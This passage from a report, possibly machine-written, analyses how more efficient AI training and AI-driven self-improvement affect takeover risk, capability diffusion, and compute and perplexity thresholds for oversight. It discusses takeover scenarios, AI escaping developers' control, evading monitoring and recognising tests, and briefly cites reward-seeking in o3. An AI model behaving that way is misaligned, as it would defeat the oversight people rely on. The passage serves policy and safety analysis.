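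In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains. They gave newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a small language-model training program and nine goals, such as using less memory or fewer training tokens. For each goal, an agent could run up to 100 experiments, each with at most ten minutes of training on one chip. The original program processed 399 million tokens in its ten minutes. The agents' best version needed 152 million to reach the required quality, which was slightly below the original's. A conventional tuning program that could only adjust preset options needed at least 388 million, so the agents had done more than tune settings.

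This is direct evidence that AI systems can find ways to train on fewer tokens. The difference from METR's result is probably largely due to the starting point, since people had already spent two years improving the speedrun. Newer models may also explain part of the difference.

The gains only partly carried over to longer runs. When Chen and colleagues trained one of the discovered programs for longer, it used 1.0 billion tokens to reach a quality that took the original 1.8 billion, a saving of 43%. Both counts include repeated text. But after an hour the original was ahead, because the agent had designed the new program's training schedule for ten-minute runs. In another experiment, an agent combined ideas from all nine goals into a new program for hour-long training, which beat the original at the same model size. Nobody has published a comparable test at commercial scale, where such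 savings would matter most for runaway AI research.

### What a runaway would mean for takeover

If an explosion does happen, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A three-month safety review would span nine months of ordinary progress at three times the normal pace, and two and a half years at ten times. By the time the review ended, developers could have already replaced the systems they tested.

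How fast AI systems improve doesn't show what they want. A runaway among well-behaved systems could end without any attempt at takeover, and might produce better safety research. The danger is that AI systems would be designing and training their own successors while people understood less and less of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that full self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable. But The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports the company's worry that, if it does arrive, misaligned behaviour that starts out rare might become more common and harder to explain, until people could no longer control the systems. The evidence of reward-seeking in o3 gives some reason to take this warning seriously, though it describes a possible future rather than a finding.

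A runaway also wouldn't immediately provide every ability that a takeover needs. Forethought expects AI systems to become superhuman at AI research before they become superhuman at other skills. Skill at improving training algorithms might carry over to breaking into computers, but much less to predicting how a government will react. Forethought thinks the delay would be short if the runaway produced a very efficient learner. A thousand people recording their work for four months would give it over 300 years of experience in a job, and it could learn most work in competitive industries within a year. This timeline also depends on companies agreeing to share their data.

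People would also keep some control at first, because a software explosion would run on chips that a company owns and can switch off, and the early rounds of improvement may last months. But the company might not stop it, because it could mistake the first signs for an unusually good quarter, and it could lose its lead by pausing.

A value of $r$ below 1 would remove much of this time pressure, but not the underlying risk. Even at $r = 0.7$, efficiency in the worked example more than quadruples in under four years with no new chips, and developers are adding chips quickly. Control could still shift gradually to AI systems during those years, though people would have longer to test the systems first.

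## What cheaper training means for who can build dangerous systems

Without runaway research, people would have longer to test new systems, but cheaper training would still let more groups build them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of a fall in training costs. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that each developer gets more performance for the same money, so the biggest spenders can build more capable systems than before. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) describes the same two effects for gains in data efficiency.

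The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021.

### How long a capability stays expensive

Suppose a leading developer trains a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP, and a smaller developer can afford only $10^{24}$. If the computation needed for that model's abilities falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the smaller developer can match it after

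$$t = \frac{\ln(10^{26}/10^{24})}{\ln g} = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

years. That is 4.2 years if the fall is 3-fold a year and 2 years if it is 10-fold. At the rental price that the nanochat project paid, and with chips at 40% of their maximum speed, the larger run costs about 210 million dollars and the smaller one about 2 million. Chips also get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would shorten the wait for someone with 2 million dollars to 3.2 or 1.7 years.

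The leading developer keeps its advantage. If it still uses $10^{26}$ FLOP to train each model, its effective compute has grown 100-fold by the time the smaller developer matches its original model. If its compute budget has also grown 5-fold a year, as the largest budgets have, its effective compute has grown 2,500-fold after two years of 10-fold annual software progress. Faster software progress therefore shortens the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread, but doesn't eliminate the leader's advantage.

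The calculation assumes that both developers know the same methods. If the leader has a secret method that makes training 10 times as efficient, the smaller developer needs another 2.1 years at the slower rate or one more year at the faster rate.

Gains that shrink at smaller scales would also delay the smaller developer. Suppose a new method gives a 100-fold gain on a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, and the gain shrinks about 2.4-fold with each tenfold cut in computation, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does. The smaller developer's run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would gain only about 17-fold, which is enough to match a run of $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP using the old method, but not one of $10^{26}$.

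The leader's advantage matters less where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues cite programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling. For example, if a model can already break into a poorly defended network, making it more capable adds little for that task. In a direct contest, though, even a small lead can decide the outcome.

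### Running a model that someone else trained

A group that can obtain a trained model doesn't need to pay for training, only for running it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of completing whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. This measure includes the cost of the extra text that newer models write before answering. Among the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, the same money pays for 25 to 100 times as much work after two years.

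Better algorithms account for about 3-fold a year of that fall in price, and cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for the rest. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

Steven Byrnes attributes the falling price of a given ability to distillation from large models into small ones that are much cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that distillation may be one reason prices fell fastest for high benchmark scores. If this is right, the fall is mostly catch-up progress. The cost of running a benchmark on the newest models has stayed flat or risen, because developers kept making models larger and having them reason for longer.

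### The open-weight lag

The best models with public weights trail the best closed ones by about four months, far less than the two to four years in the worked example. The main reason is that the companies releasing public weights have large budgets. Many of them can also learn from the leaders' models. If a leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5-fold from budgets and 3-fold from software), a developer four months behind has only 2.5 times less effective compute. If software progress is 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, that developer has 3.7 times less.

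Once such a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run them privately and train away the model's refusals, and the company can't take them back. So a small group may get an ability within months, years before it could afford to train a model with that ability itself.

Four months is probably too short an estimate for some abilities, because it comes from benchmarks, which can be misleading. Some smaller models, for example, did well on older puzzles but failed on ARC-AGI-3. An open model could match a closed one on familiar tests and still be much worse at unfamiliar work, which a takeover attempt would involve.

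The cost of data might slow imitators more than the cost of computation, because better algorithms can reduce the computation needed for training but don't make an hour of a surgeon's time cheaper. But an imitator can avoid much of the cost of expert demonstrations by training on the answers of a model whose developer has already paid for them. Greater data efficiency would reduce the cost further. It would also make removing dangerous material from training data less effective as a safety measure, because a model that learns from a few examples could pick up a skill from whatever the filters missed.

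Relying on a stronger teacher model slows imitators only while the leader controls access to that model. The leader can hide the model's reasoning, close suspicious accounts, or keep a dangerous model for internal use, where imitators can't query it for training data. This protection ends when a model of similar strength has public weights, because anyone can then distil that model. The protection also doesn't stop a well-funded rival from developing the same ability independently.

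### Why a fixed compute threshold drifts

Several governments use training computation to decide which models need special oversight, because developers can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change this threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP, and its main duties apply only to companies with over 500 million dollars in yearly revenue. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance far beyond the state.

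A federal threshold is still a proposal. In October 2026 David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft would treat models above $10^{25}$ FLOP as frontier systems. Sacks said the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He put leading models at about $10^{27}$ FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

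Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold will cover more and more companies. At nanochat's rental price, $10^{25}$ FLOP costs about 21 million dollars. If the price of computation keeps halving every two years, the same amount will cost about 5 million dollars in four years.

But the same threshold also misses a growing number of capable models. GPT-4's training compute was above the European threshold, while gpt-oss-20b, which nearly matched GPT-4's MMLU score, used less than a thirtieth of the threshold amount.

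Lawmakers therefore have to choose what the line is for. This table shows where a line of $10^{25}$ FLOP would have to be after three years to serve each purpose:

| Purpose of the line | If required compute falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every model with at least the original level of ability | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ FLOP |
| Cover only the largest runs, with budgets growing 5-fold a year | $1.25 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP | $1.25 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP |

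A run of $10^{22}$ FLOP costs about 20,000 dollars, so a compute threshold that tracked a fixed level of ability could soon apply to university projects. A threshold that tracked the largest runs would be easier to administer, but it would stop covering older abilities just as more people gained access to them. This problem is milder if new methods help mainly in very large runs, because models below the threshold then improve more slowly than the frontier does, and the threshold corresponds to a similar level of ability for longer.

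Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that even frontier models are not as far above these lines as Sacks thought. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, which would put them below California's line. Anthropic itself may still be covered, since its largest models could be above the line.

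backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, calls this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computation. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, which would be hard to hide. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP needs only about 290. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause couldn't last as long.

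Vladimir Nesov replies that models with the most dangerous abilities may still take more compute to train. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and that methods introduced since then give a 3-fold gain, so matching it would still take $10^{26}$ FLOP. The distinction matters because Anthropic's statement covers typical models, while an agreement would aim to control the most dangerous ones. But if the 3-fold gain he assumes recurred four times, the compute needed would fall by a further factor of 81.

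### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure that would count efficiency gains directly, and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers would each adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

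On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

A perplexity limit avoids part of the drift that affects compute thresholds. If a better algorithm or better text lets a developer reach a lower loss with the same computation, the model moves closer to the perplexity limit but no closer to a compute threshold. This matters because Cotra and Denain can't yet attribute the recent, faster fall in OpenAI's loss to computation alone.

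A limit on perplexity would also barely register some major advances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet OpenAI's models learned to reason at length over that period.

Anthropic's chief science officer made this his main objection. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argues that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Faisal gives the figures, which use Anthropic's version of a combined capability index:

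| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as one another, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could cheat with almost no downside. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he argues that changes to training could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. For instance, a developer might move some of its code data from pre-training to a stage after the loss is measured.

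Honest developers would also struggle to compare results, because their models can split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.9 per token, for a total of 225. Another splits the same passage into 200 tokens and has the same total loss, so its average is 1.125. The second model looks worse but predicts the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but developers would still have to agree on a test text that nobody had trained on.

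Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's worry is reasonable given the signs of reward-seeking in o3.

He would keep loss as one measure and add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Together, these measures would be much harder to game than loss alone, but applying them would take more judgement, and some models might recognise the tests.

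Any such limit would hold back only the developers who accept it, in effect creating a performance ceiling for them. Software would keep improving elsewhere, and a group with a hundredth of their computation could catch up to the limit in two to four years. That would still leave useful but limited time for safety research.

### More builders against more time to prepare

The access effect raises the number of groups that could lose control of a dangerous system. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of losing control of such a system in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then about 5% with five developers and about 40% with 50. Real developers use similar methods, so their failures wouldn't be independent, but newcomers may be more careless than the leaders.

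However, a system that escaped its developers' control would still have to defeat defenders to take over. By the time a small group can build a system, larger developers should have much stronger ones, which defenders would use. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a leading model that finds and helps to fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They also warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack can be far easier than defence. Cheap training therefore probably adds more to the risk of misuse and serious accidents than to the risk of takeover.

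Defenders need time to prepare, and they can start when a leading developer discovers a dangerous ability, which may be well before it releases the model. If open models gain the same ability four months after that release, companies may have time to repair widely used software, but probably not every old machine in hospitals and power stations. Defenders lose some of this time if the developer doesn't test for the ability or tell anyone about it. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend that governments require large developers to evaluate their models and share what they find.

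Caution is also harder for a developer whose rivals are close behind. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. A six-week delay uses up over a third of a four-month lead if rivals don't also slow down. Developers who fear losing their lead may test less, which would increase the risk from the most capable systems.

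The most capable AI systems are the most likely to be able to take over, and a few large companies will probably build them first. Defences against imitators don't protect against this danger, and the strongest defensive system could itself be untrustworthy. As long as the most capable systems need the most computation, close oversight of the largest developers would cover most of the risk.

Byrnes's prediction is the main exception. If a new kind of learner needed only $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train, its training would fall 500 times below the European threshold and would run on about ten chips. No threshold now in force would apply to it, and inspectors would have almost no chance of finding it. A small team could then be the first to build a superintelligence, and nobody else would have a stronger system to defend against it.
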